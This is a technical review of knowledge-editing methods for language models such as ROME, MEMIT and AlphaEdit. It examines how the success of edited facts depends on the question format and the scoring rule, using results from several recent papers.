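# Edited facts under completion, open-question, multiple-choice and yes/no formats

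## What an edited fact is and the four ways of asking for it

Knowledge editing, or model editing, covers techniques for changing individual facts in a trained language model. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Some of those facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. An editor instead makes a small, targeted change so that the model gives a new answer about one subject and otherwise behaves as before. Researchers have mostly tested editors on open models of modest size, about 7 to 8 billion parameters in recent work. They usually check an edit with the same sentence they used to make it, but a model that passes this check can still fail when someone asks for the same fact in another form.

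In the literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME, on which much later work builds, and describes an edit as replacing the object o in a triple (s, r, o) with a new object. The paper also introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such replacements. Its first record, reproduced in *CollabEdit* (2024), concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux and replaces French with English in the triple (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). English is the edit target, the object the edit should install, and French is the original answer, the object the model gave before the edit.

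The original answer depends on the model, so the one listed in a dataset may not match it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, noticed that the old objects listed in their datasets did not fully match what their models had held before editing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, avoided the problem by asking the unedited model each question and recording its reply. For example, when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the unedited model answered "Aubert", and the edit target was the true discoverer, John Russell Hind. Edit targets can also be false, as in the Darrieux edit, which installs a falsehood so that nobody can mistake old knowledge for a successful edit.

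### Four formats

Someone who wants to know whether the Darrieux edit worked can ask in four ways.

| Format | Prompt | Is a candidate answer visible? | Required output | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion (cloze) | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | No | The object's words: "English" | Near 0% for an exact answer; 50% if the rule only ranks English against French |
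| Open question | "What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux?" | No | The object's words, in free text | Near 0% |
| Multiple choice | "What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux? A. French B. English" | Yes, beside a rival | A letter: "B" | 50% with two options, 33% with three |
| Yes/no or true/false | "True or false: the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." | Yes, alone | One word: "True" | 50% for a coin toss; 100% for a model that always answers "True", if every statement tested is an edited one |

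Completion and open questions both require the model to produce the answer. "Near 0%" for guessing is slightly simplified, since a guesser who recognised the relation could name a language at random. CounterFact has about 60 different objects per relation on average, so such a guesser would be right about one time in 60.

The multiple-choice format shows the model the possible answers and asks it to pick one. Gu and colleagues list the original answer and the edit target as options A and B and tell the model to reply with only the letter. A second version adds option C for "uncertain". Guessing scores 50 percent on the two-option version, but the unedited model's score is a better baseline. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the edit target in 40.7 percent of these questions when the target was listed first and in 38.4 percent when it was listed second, averaged over three wordings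 of the template. The edit targets in this study are true facts, so the unedited model may well have partly known some of them.

True/false prompts show the model only one candidate answer. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to act as a strict fact-checker, give it the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and accept only "True" or "False" in reply. Accuracy is the share of "True" answers after excluding cases where the model gave neither word before the edit and cases where it answered "True" both before and after. Under this rule, an edited model that picked between the two words at random would score 50 percent if the unedited model had rejected every statement, and less if the unedited model had accepted some. An edited model that always answered "True" would score 100 percent. Pairing each edited statement with the original ("the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux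 is French"), which the edited model should reject, would lower that score to 50 percent.

### How locate-then-edit changes the weights

ROME is one of the "locate-then-edit" methods, which first identify where in the network a model retrieves a fact and then change the weights there. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the state at each token separately.

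To locate the fact in the model, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens until the model tended to lose the fact, then restored single internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. They ran this on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. States just before the answer mattered, as expected. The new finding was that the feed-forward modules in the middle layers also mattered at the last token of the subject. They interpret such a module as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W multiplies a vector that represents the subject (the key, k) to produce a vector that carries properties of the subject (the value, v). Editing the fact then means changing W so that the key for Danielle Darrieux retrieves a different value.

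To find the key k, the editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Danielle Darrieux", each with a different random opening. It records the vector that reaches W at the last token of the name in each text, then averages these vectors to get k. The relation plays no part in this step because it doesn't appear in the texts.

**Finding the value.** The editor now looks for a vector that would make the model say "English". It overrides the module's output at the last token of "Darrieux" with a trial vector z, feeds in the edit prompt, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

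average over openings x of −log P("English" | x + "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is") + drift penalty.

The first term falls as "English" becomes more probable as the continuation. The drift penalty compares the model's predictions for "Danielle Darrieux is a" with those of the unedited model, to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model treats her as. ROME runs this search for at most 20 steps to get v, and has not yet changed any weights.

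**Changing the weights.** What remains is to find a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k = v. ROME has a closed formula for it:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying Δ by k cancels the fraction and leaves v − Wk, the difference between the value wanted and the value that the old weights retrieve. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. It shapes the change to disturb other keys as little as possible.

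ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. They gave up the exact equality and minimised the total squared error instead, so that (W + Δ)k only approximates v for each fact. With the new keys stacked in a matrix K, the solution is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

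where R holds the gaps between the wanted values and the ones the old weights produce, and C₀ again stands for the keys already in use. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, the six numbered 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, with each layer supplying part of the correction. Liu and colleagues show that most later locate-then-edit methods are variants of this one objective. AlphaEdit, which recurs in the experiments on answer formats, adds a projection that confines Δ to directions orthogonal to the knowledge it should preserve.

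The new fact appears in only one piece of text, the edit prompt followed by the tokens of the edit target. The random openings vary only what comes before it, and the drift penalty and the Wikipedia sample protect what the model has already learned. No term in the objective rewards the model for answering a direct question about Darrieux's mother tongue, for picking English over French in a list, or for calling the edited statement true. If the edited model does these things, it is because the rest of the network happens to use the altered vector at "Darrieux" suitably. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a ROME edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement reversed need separate edits.

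### Other kinds of editor

Fine-tuning is the simplest alternative. It continues ordinary training on the new fact, often in a single layer and sometimes with a limit on how much any weight can change. Hypernetwork editors such as KE and MEND first train a second network to convert a new fact into a weight change. This preparation takes hours or days, but each edit then takes about a tenth of a second. Like ROME, both kinds of method usually work from a prompt and the tokens that should follow it.

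Memory-based editors (GRACE, WISE, SERAC) keep the original weights and store new facts in added parameters or memory modules, which take over when a prompt appears to concern an edited fact. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) prints such a prompt for the Darrieux edit. It starts with worked examples about other people's mother tongues, then states that Darrieux's is English, then gives the sentence to complete.

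### Scoring rules

Researchers call the success rate on the edit prompt *efficacy*, but they compute it in different ways, and the same edited model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the method. The methods differ in what counts as the right answer and in how the model produces the scored tokens.

The usual rule on CounterFact compares two probabilities. The Darrieux edit succeeds if, after the edit prompt, the model gives "English" a higher probability than "French". This test is lenient because a third word may be more probable than either. Exact match is stricter, requiring the model's output to match the edit target token for token. Liu and colleagues scored the same edits under both rules. For AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, efficacy on CounterFact was 96.4 percent by probability comparison and 86.0 percent by exact match. On WikiCounterfact, another set of edits, the figures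 were 86.7 and 42.0 percent.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, not from its own earlier output. In an example from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the question is who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". If the edited model would begin its answer with "Albert", the scorer marks that token wrong, replaces it with "Wilhelm", and has the model predict the next one. The model may well then continue with "Conrad". The usual score is the proportion of matching tokens, so the edit gets partial credit for a name that the model would never have produced by itself. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how this happens in one pass, with the query and correct answer entered together and a token predicted at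 every position.

In free generation, or autoregressive decoding, the model continues from what it has already written, as it would in use, so an early mistake carries over into the rest of the answer. Gu and colleagues applied both procedures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a series of edits from zsRE, a dataset of questions. They scored free generation by exact match and with a judge, a stronger language model used to check whether the reply agrees with the target.

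| Efficacy on zsRE (%) | Teacher forcing, token match | Free generation, exact match | Free generation, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The first row shows that an unedited model already scores 45.7 percent under teacher forcing, so an efficacy in the nineties is a smaller gain than it suggests. AlphaEdit scores higher with the judge than with exact match, as expected from a grader that accepts rewording, but RLEdit, a hypernetwork editor, scores lower. A likely reason for the lower score is reply length. The targets rarely exceed five tokens, but the evaluation template allows replies of up to 512, and the judge's instructions count repeated or contradictory answers as incorrect.

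Yang and colleagues separated these influences by changing one setting at a time on 3,000 single edits to Llama-3-8b. Replacing teacher forcing with free generation, while still cutting the output at the target's length, lowered ROME's score slightly (98.5 to 96.7 percent) and that of the memory-based editor WISE more (90.8 to 76.5). Removing the cut had a far larger effect. With a model as judge, ROME scored 95.4 percent on output cut to the target's length and 47.8 percent when generation continued until the model stopped on its own. A fine-tuning editor fell from 100 to 20.2 percent. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. Adding task instructions to the prompt helped the models stop, but the fine-tuned model still scored more than 20 points lower without the cut.

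These low scores combine two faults, failing to learn the edit and failing to finish a sentence. A model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times has learned the edit but lost some of its ability to finish a sentence. That is a failure for anyone who wants a usable assistant, but closer to a success for anyone testing whether the fact is available in a given format. Recent papers use different criteria for success. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core metric, on the ground that teacher forcing overestimates what a model can produce. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lets the model generate a continuation as long as the longer of the two objects and counts a hit if the edit target appears anywhere in it. The same continuation also shows whether the original answer is still there. This rule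 allows for rambling, but it uses the length of the known answers to decide where the text ends, which no user could do.

The scoring rule also affects comparisons between formats. Teacher forcing mainly helps completions and open questions whose answers run to several tokens. A multiple-choice letter or the word "True" is normally a single token, so there is no earlier answer token to correct. The Darrieux edit also gains little, because "English" is usually one token. When a study compares a teacher-forced completion score with a multiple-choice score, part of the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

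### Statements in CounterFact, questions in zsRE

The field's two dominant benchmarks, CounterFact and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), phrase their edits differently. CounterFact uses statements to complete, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", where the edit replaces Ankara with Glasgow. zsRE uses questions, such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", with the target 1958. QAEdit, which Yang and colleagues built from existing question-answering datasets, also uses questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" An open question is therefore a new format for a CounterFact edit but the original format for a zsRE edit, for which a statement to complete is new.

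Some CounterFact prompts include a question but still count as completions by the definition used here, because the model has to finish a statement. For example, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) lists an edit with the prompt "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" and the target "Manila".

Both benchmarks include paraphrases, but these keep the format of the edit, so a high paraphrase score does not show that an edit carries over to other formats. The paraphrases for Darrieux are unfinished statements, "Danielle Darrieux, a native" and "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", each placed after an unrelated sentence. The zsRE paraphrase for the Panzer 58 is another question. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues illustrate generalisation with the question "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", but the CounterFact paraphrases they use to measure it end in a statement for the model to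 complete. They also note that the efficacy prompt exactly matches what the editor received.

The benchmarks also differ in whether their targets are true. CounterFact uses false targets to which the model assigns low probability before the edit, while zsRE uses true ones. Unedited GPT-J already gave the target as its top prediction for 26.4 percent of 10,000 zsRE edits. Differences between CounterFact and zsRE results can therefore reflect the phrasing of the edit, the plausibility of the target, or both.

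The choice of benchmark affects how close a multiple-choice or true/false test comes to the wording of the edit. For CounterFact, Liu and colleagues built their true/false statements by joining the edit prompt to the edit target, which reproduces the edited sentence word for word. For zsRE, they had to rewrite each question as a statement, such as "Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology." Gu and colleagues edited with zsRE questions and placed the same questions above the answer options, so their multiple-choice test keeps the wording of the edit and changes only what follows.

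## When a fact is edited as a statement and asked as a question, or the reverse

Facts are edited as questions in zsRE and as statements in CounterFact, so either dataset could be used to test whether an edit carries over to the other format. Few researchers have run that test. The clearest result comes from Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024). They found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that, in about 70 percent of cases, facts edited as zsRE questions did not appear when the model had a statement to complete.

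### Question edits tested on statements

Gupta and colleagues ran this check to choose a dataset for their main experiments, in which they edited the same model many times. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are base models trained to continue text, with no further training as assistants. They were concerned that an edit on the question "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" might teach such a model how to reply to a question without changing the fact itself. So they took edits that had succeeded on the question and gave the model the start of the matching statement, "The architect of Villa Kampen is".

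They print two failures, both from ROME edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Edit question | Edit target | Statement to complete | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?" | 1904 | "Martha Neumark was born on" | "April 15, 1869, in New York City" |
| "The college Herb Pomeroy attended was what?" | Harvard University | "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" | "Oxford University" |

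The wording of the test statement complicates the Neumark example. "Was born on" calls for a day and a month, but the edit target is a year, so the model could not give the target immediately without breaking the grammar. The year it eventually gave was still wrong. The Pomeroy example is harder to explain by wording, because a university's name fits the statement and the model gave a different university from the target. The edit questions are also oddly worded. Without its question mark, "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?" is a statement to complete, and it matches the edit more closely than the test statement does.

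Gupta and colleagues argue that if the fact does not turn up in completed text, "all we've done is train a QA model and not edited knowledge". The 70 percent figure supports part of this claim, that most of the edits did not carry over to the statement, but it does not show that the edits taught question answering. A model that had learned to answer questions should also do better on questions about other people, and the test included none. Gupta and colleagues also treat completion as the true test of knowledge. That is reasonable for a base model, but a chat assistant mostly receives questions, so one could equally object that a CounterFact edit only trains it to complete sentences.

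The figure is hard to interpret because the appendix that describes the test omits the number of edits, the scoring rule and any result for the unedited model. zsRE targets are true, so an unedited model would complete some of the statements correctly, and the edits may account for less than the remaining 30 percent. On the other hand, if Gupta and colleagues judged the question by a lenient rule and the statement by what the model wrote, some of the 70 percent would also have failed on the question under the same rule as the statement.

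Yang and colleagues tested rewording in Llama-3-8b, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. When the model wrote its answers freely, ROME's zsRE edits succeeded on 82.0 percent of the original questions and 78.9 percent of reworded ones. Rewording alone therefore probably cannot account for most of a 70 percent failure rate, although GPT-2 XL may have been more sensitive to it.

After this check, Gupta and colleagues used only CounterFact, editing and testing with statements. They did not try the reverse combination of formats.

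### Statement edits tested on questions

There is little direct evidence on facts edited as statements and asked as questions. A simple test would be to make the Darrieux edit with the usual statement, prompt the model with both that statement and the question "What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux?", and score both replies by the same rule. Several benchmarks come close to this test without reporting the comparison.

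In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-J and Vicuna-7B with statements such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", then measured how many edited facts the models could recall. GPT-J recalled 96.2 percent after editing with MEMIT, 88.3 percent with ROME and 73.2 percent with the hypernetwork editor MEND. They describe the recall prompts as manually written templates, but they use that term for both questions and statements, so recall may have been tested only in the format used for the edits.

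A second measure in the same paper, the share of test items for which the model recalls every individual fact involved, seems closer to a test by question. Unedited GPT-J scores 100 percent because Zhong and colleagues had discarded any fact that it failed to recall. They tested recall with what they call question templates, preceded by eight worked examples. If they used the same prompts after editing, MEMIT's 91.3 percent and ROME's 84.6 percent mean that statement edits mostly still work when the model is asked questions, at least when worked examples show it how to reply.

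In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that researchers check edits with either a statement or a question, and they give an example of the same fact in both forms: "The head of government of United Kingdom is" and "Who is the head of government of United Kingdom?" But they report one accuracy per method and dataset, so their results cannot show whether accuracy differs between the two forms.

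The re-evaluation by Yang and colleagues suggests that an edit made on a statement can survive being tested as a question. Their test prompt begins with "Please answer the question" and labels what follows as a question. By their description, CounterFact's unfinished statements also go into this frame, so a model edited on a statement is tested on the same statement presented as a question. In Llama-3-8b, with free generation, no cut in the output and a model as judge, ROME scored 87.7 percent on CounterFact and MEMIT 88.2 percent. On zsRE, where the edits were already questions, they scored 82.0 and 80.3 percent. However, the frame leaves the words of the edit prompt intact, and CounterFact's targets tend to be short, which makes a correct reply easier to finish.

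The only side-by-side figures come from two-hop prompts, which require the model to combine the edited fact with a second one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, edited GPT-J on single statements with PMET, a successor to MEMIT, and tested the combined fact both as a statement to complete and as a question. For example, if an edit changes the author of *Paradiso* from Dante to Mark Twain, the model should complete "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of" with the USA and give the same answer to "What country does the author of Paradiso hold citizenship in?" The edited fact is the first of the two facts in this example, but it is the second when an edit changes Spain's capital to Hartford and the prompt is "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

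| Accuracy on two-hop facts (%) | Edited fact first, question | Edited fact first, statement | Edited fact second, question | Edited fact second, statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 50.6 | 20.3 | 41.7 | 18.6 |
| After PMET | 64.3 | 43.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

When the edited fact came first, the edited model did better on questions than on statements, although the edits were statements. Unedited GPT-J was already 30 points better on questions, so this gap doesn't show that the edits favour them. (The unedited model's scores presumably refer to the original answers, as they do in the paper's main results.) Relative to these baselines, accuracy rose by 23 points on statements and 14 on questions, so the edit may carry over slightly better in its own format. When the edited fact came second, accuracy collapsed in both formats, so the fact's position in the chain mattered far more than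 the phrasing.

A correct answer about Twain's citizenship suggests that the model could use the edited authorship to answer a question, which is encouraging for single-hop questions. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the model may have missed the second step. Recent work has mostly focused on that second step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and another editor, CaKE, get only about 30 percent of questions right when the model must connect the edited fact to something it already knew. This is well below PMET's 64 percent, but the two figures come from different questions.

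*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that after ROME edited the first fact in a chain, the model sometimes gave the edit target itself when the question asked for the final answer. By the paper's measure, this bias reached 55.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in unedited GPT-J. The same bias would produce the right answer to a direct question, so even a high single-hop score would not prove that the model had understood the question.

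### Separating format from scoring

Comparing a question with a statement is misleading if the two are scored by different rules, even when they are otherwise well matched. Yang and colleagues took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers with six methods, and scored the edits twice. The average score was 96.8 percent under the usual procedure and 38.5 percent under their own, which was modelled on ordinary question-answering tests. The edits and the tests used the same questions, so none of this 58-point difference comes from a switch between question and statement.

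They attribute the difference to four faults in the usual procedure.

| Component | Usual procedure | Yang and colleagues' procedure | Errors that the usual procedure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The edit prompt alone | The prompt with a task instruction | Edits that work only on the bare prompt |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation | Errors that grow out of an early wrong token |
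| Length | Output cut at the target's length | Output runs to a natural stop, such as a full stop or line break | Repetition and false additions |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | A model as judge, or exact match | Wrong answers that share words with the target |

One edit from their paper shows how a change of scoring can look like a change of format. The question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the edit target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under teacher forcing, the edited model predicts "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five words match, so the edit scores 60 percent.

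Suppose a researcher then tests whether the edit carries over to a statement. The researcher prompts the model with "The song 'If I Were a Boy' was written by" and lets it write freely, and it answers "Beyoncé". The statement scores zero, 60 points below the question's score under teacher forcing, so the edit appears to be lost when the format changes. But the model also fails the original question when it writes freely, answering "Beyoncé is the writer", so both formats score zero. The edit had never worked, and the question scored higher only because teacher forcing supplied "BC" after the model's first mistake.

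Scoring can also hide an effect of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested their 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8b with and without the task instruction. Each cell in the table below gives the score on the bare question, then the score with the instruction. FT-M is a fine-tuning editor.

| Scoring rule (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token match | 100 → 93.7 | 98.5 → 93.0 | 96.5 → 90.7 | 99.8 → 41.2 | 90.8 → 83.8 |
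| Free generation, cut at target length, token match | 100 → 80.0 | 96.7 → 85.1 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 99.6 → 3.6 | 76.5 → 59.2 |
| Free generation, cut at target length, model as judge | 100 → 75.1 | 95.4 → 78.3 | 88.6 → 70.4 | 99.2 → 0.3 | 70.0 → 48.2 |
| Free generation to a natural stop, model as judge | 20.2 → 52.8 | 47.8 → 55.6 | 46.1 → 52.9 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 4.6 → 10.8 |

The instruction lowers FT-M's score by about 6 points under teacher forcing and by 20 when the model writes freely, so teacher forcing misses most of the drop. In the last row, where the output runs to a natural stop, the instruction raises the score for every method except GRACE, because it helps the model finish its answer. A researcher could report that the instruction harms these edits or that it helps them, depending only on which of these rules they used. This change of prompt is small, and switching from a question to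 a statement leaves at least as much room for such confusion.

The rules diverge even more after many edits. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. The usual probability rule only ranks the edit target against the original answer. The paper's generation rule checks up to 50 tokens of output and counts a success only if the edit target appears and the original answer does not.

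| Editor, after 1,000 edits | Success by probability (%) | Success by generation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 51.5 | 1.8 |
| IKE, an in-context editor | 68.8 | 0.4 |

MEND's 51.5 percent is about what random guessing would produce, and its probability scores on paraphrases and unrelated facts were also close to 50 percent. The edits seem to have badly damaged the model, which generated the right answer for 1.3 percent of the unrelated facts, against 48.1 percent before editing. Yang and colleagues found the same collapse in two other models, where MEND scored zero after 1,000 successive edits even under teacher forcing. EMMET, a locate-then-edit method, had a similar gap between measures in Park and colleagues' test on zsRE, scoring 57.7 percent by probability and 0.1 percent by generation.

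IKE's 68.8 percent, by contrast, is well above chance, and the model still gave the right answer for 37.7 percent of the unrelated facts, so it had not broken down. Park and colleagues' 0.4 percent is surprisingly low for a method that places the new fact in the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured 95.1 percent accuracy for IKE on CounterFact in Mistral-7B, even with all the edits in its memory at once. The low score may therefore depend on how Park and colleagues built the prompt, or on how strict their rule was.

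That rule rejects some answers that most readers would accept. In one of their examples, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actor Jalil Lespert to Dutch. Given "The mother tongue of Jalil Lespert is", the edited model continued with "Dutch. He is fluent in English and has a good understanding of French". The edit fails because the word "French" appears, even though the model gave the target answer and knowing some French does not contradict it. Other rejections are fair. After an edit that moved the Spanish city of Melilla to Europe, the model wrote "Europe" and then placed the city in the northernmost part of Africa.

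The original answer can reappear at many points in 50 tokens of text. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found it among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46 percent of cases after a ROME edit. An edit still passes the probability rule in such cases if its target ranks higher than the original answer, but it fails the generation rule if the original answer appears even once.

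## Choosing the edited answer from a list of options

A multiple-choice question lists the edited model's original answer next to the edit target, and the model has to choose the target instead. Edits made with some methods often fail this test. Gu and colleagues found that after editing with RLEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the edit target in reply to 72.5 percent of questions but chose it from a list only 41.9 percent of the time. After editing with AlphaEdit, the same model chose the target about as often as it wrote it.

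### What the model has to do

The Darrieux edit makes "English" more probable as the next word of a sentence. When the options are "A. French" and "B. English", the next word should be "B". The model has to compare the two languages with what it has stored about Darrieux, select one, and output the matching letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied these steps in two unedited models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using school science questions with four options, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal states. Right after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option. The researchers then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in the same order. At the end of the list, the probes could still identify the position of the winning text but not its new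 letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to pick a text first and look up its letter afterwards.

An edited model can thus name the wrong letter either because it still ranks "French" above "English", or because it ranks "English" higher but fails to connect it with "B". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a synthetic task to separate knowledge of an answer from the ability to handle the multiple-choice format, and identifies a bias towards particular letters as one reason models fail at the format.

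### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues call their test SA-MCQ, short for Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question. To build it, they asked the unedited Llama model questions from zsRE and had it write passages supporting its answers. They then showed it those passages, asked again, and kept only the questions whose answers stayed the same, which left 1,000. They edited the correct answers into the model with AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit and asked the same questions with the original and correct answers as options, either alone or with "uncertain" as a third.

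*Surface compliance* is their term for an edited model that generates the target, by exact match in free generation, but does not select it from a list of options. In their example, the edited model answers "DC Universe" when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but picks its original answer, "New Gods", when given both as options. The converse, *surface failure*, is a model that selects the target but does not generate it.

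The table compares the two formats after one round of editing, with no supporting passage in the prompt.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Generates the target, exact match (%) | Selects the target (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | +15.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | −30.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | −21.2 |

Compared with the unedited model, RLEdit raised generation by 54 points but selection by only 8. UltraEdit raised them by 40 and 4. If both columns cover the same 1,000 edits, at least 30.6 percent of the RLEdit edits and 21.2 percent of the UltraEdit edits showed surface compliance. For AlphaEdit the share could be anywhere from zero to 20.6 percent, because its two totals are equal, and any facts that the model generated but did not select could be offset by others that it selected but did not generate.

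The edits changed the model's probabilities considerably, even where they barely changed which option it chose. Gu and colleagues measured how much the target's log-probability exceeded the original answer's when the model saw only the question. For RLEdit the average difference was 8.17, which makes the target about 3,500 times as probable as the original answer, assuming natural logarithms. When the two answers were listed as options below the question, the model still chose the target less than half the time.

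Gu and colleagues' AlphaEdit result does not support their general conclusion that surface compliance is pervasive and that generation metrics capture it "rather than genuine parametric reconfiguration". They say that AlphaEdit effectively modified the model's memory. Its generation score of 78.0 percent accurately predicted how often the model would select the target, but RLEdit's score of 72.5 percent did not. A high generation score therefore doesn't show whether the model will choose the edited answer in a multiple-choice question.

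They also make the gap look larger than it is by comparing selection with the average of three generation scores, one of which uses teacher forcing. AlphaEdit's selection score is 7 points below that average, and UltraEdit's is 31 points below. Compared with exact match alone, AlphaEdit's selection score is no lower, and UltraEdit's is 21 points lower.

The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated the target in 13.2 percent of cases before editing, and in 64.0 percent after editing with AlphaEdit, 42.9 percent with RLEdit and 23.3 percent with UltraEdit. The paper shows Qwen's selection rates only in a bar chart without numbers, so the size of the gap between generation and selection is hard to determine for this model.

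### Conflicts over which examples the results cover

According to the paper's text, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit selected the target even less often than the unedited model. But in the figures above they selected it more often, at 41.9 and 37.3 percent respectively, against 33.7 percent for the unedited model. The text and table conflict in the same way when the prompt includes an irrelevant passage, with both editors slightly below the unedited model in the text and slightly above it in the table.

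The text describes charts, which may cover different examples from the table. According to its caption, one chart covers surface-compliance cases. According to the appendix, all experiments cover only surface-failure cases unless they separate the two groups, which would apply to both that chart and the table. Neither statement fits the definitions, under which an edited model should select the target in none of the surface-compliance cases and all of the surface-failure cases, so a rate of 41.9 percent cannot come from either group.

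Two other figures are hard to reconcile with the described set-up. Gu and colleagues say that the original answer and the target differ in all 1,000 examples, yet the unedited model generated the target 18.1 percent of the time. In a separate check on the unedited model, adding the "uncertain" option raised the share of target choices from about 40 to about 50 percent, although an extra option would normally take choices away from the other two. Gu and colleagues do not explain either result, and they do not say whether the selection figures in the table above come from the two-option or three-option version.

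These problems matter most when comparing formats. If the selection figures cover only some of the edits, subtracting them from generation scores for all the edits is not valid. Comparisons between editors are less affected, since AlphaEdit leads RLEdit by 37 points on selection and by only 6 on generation. But if the subset depends on what each edited model generated, the comparison between editors also covers different facts for each editor.

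### Whether a wrong choice means a failed edit

Gu and colleagues infer from a wrong choice that the edit never replaced the old fact in the model's memory. This inference calls for caution because even the unedited model selected the target in 33.7 percent of cases, although the list included the answer it had given both times when asked twice. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found frequent disagreement between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

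A rough calculation suggests how much of RLEdit's gap this could explain. Suppose a model selects a successfully edited answer 66.3 percent of the time, the rate at which the unedited model selects its own answers, and selects the target 33.7 percent of the time where the edit failed. The RLEdit model generates 72.5 percent of targets, so it would select the target in about 57 percent of cases. That accounts for half of the drop from 72.5 to 41.9 percent and leaves about 15 points unexplained. AlphaEdit's 79.4 percent is well above what the same calculation predicts, so its edits were, if anything, easier to select than the unedited model's answers.

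Because the edit targets are true, however, the unedited model may have been able to select some from a list that it could not generate, and the same ability would help an edited model. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage in a second round of editing, which gave the already edited models a false answer to each question, such as Karl Ludwig Harding as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene. The model then selected the new target in 56.6 percent of cases with AlphaEdit, 8.4 percent with RLEdit and 8.0 percent with UltraEdit. Without matching generation scores, these figures do not show whether the edits failed only in selection or failed altogether. When a third round edited the true answers back in, AlphaEdit reached only 56.8 percent, compared with 79.4 percent in the first round.

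Gu and colleagues also placed short passages before the question. The table gives the share of cases in which the model selected the target after the first round of editing.

| Passage in the prompt | Unedited (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | RLEdit (%) | UltraEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports the original answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the target | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
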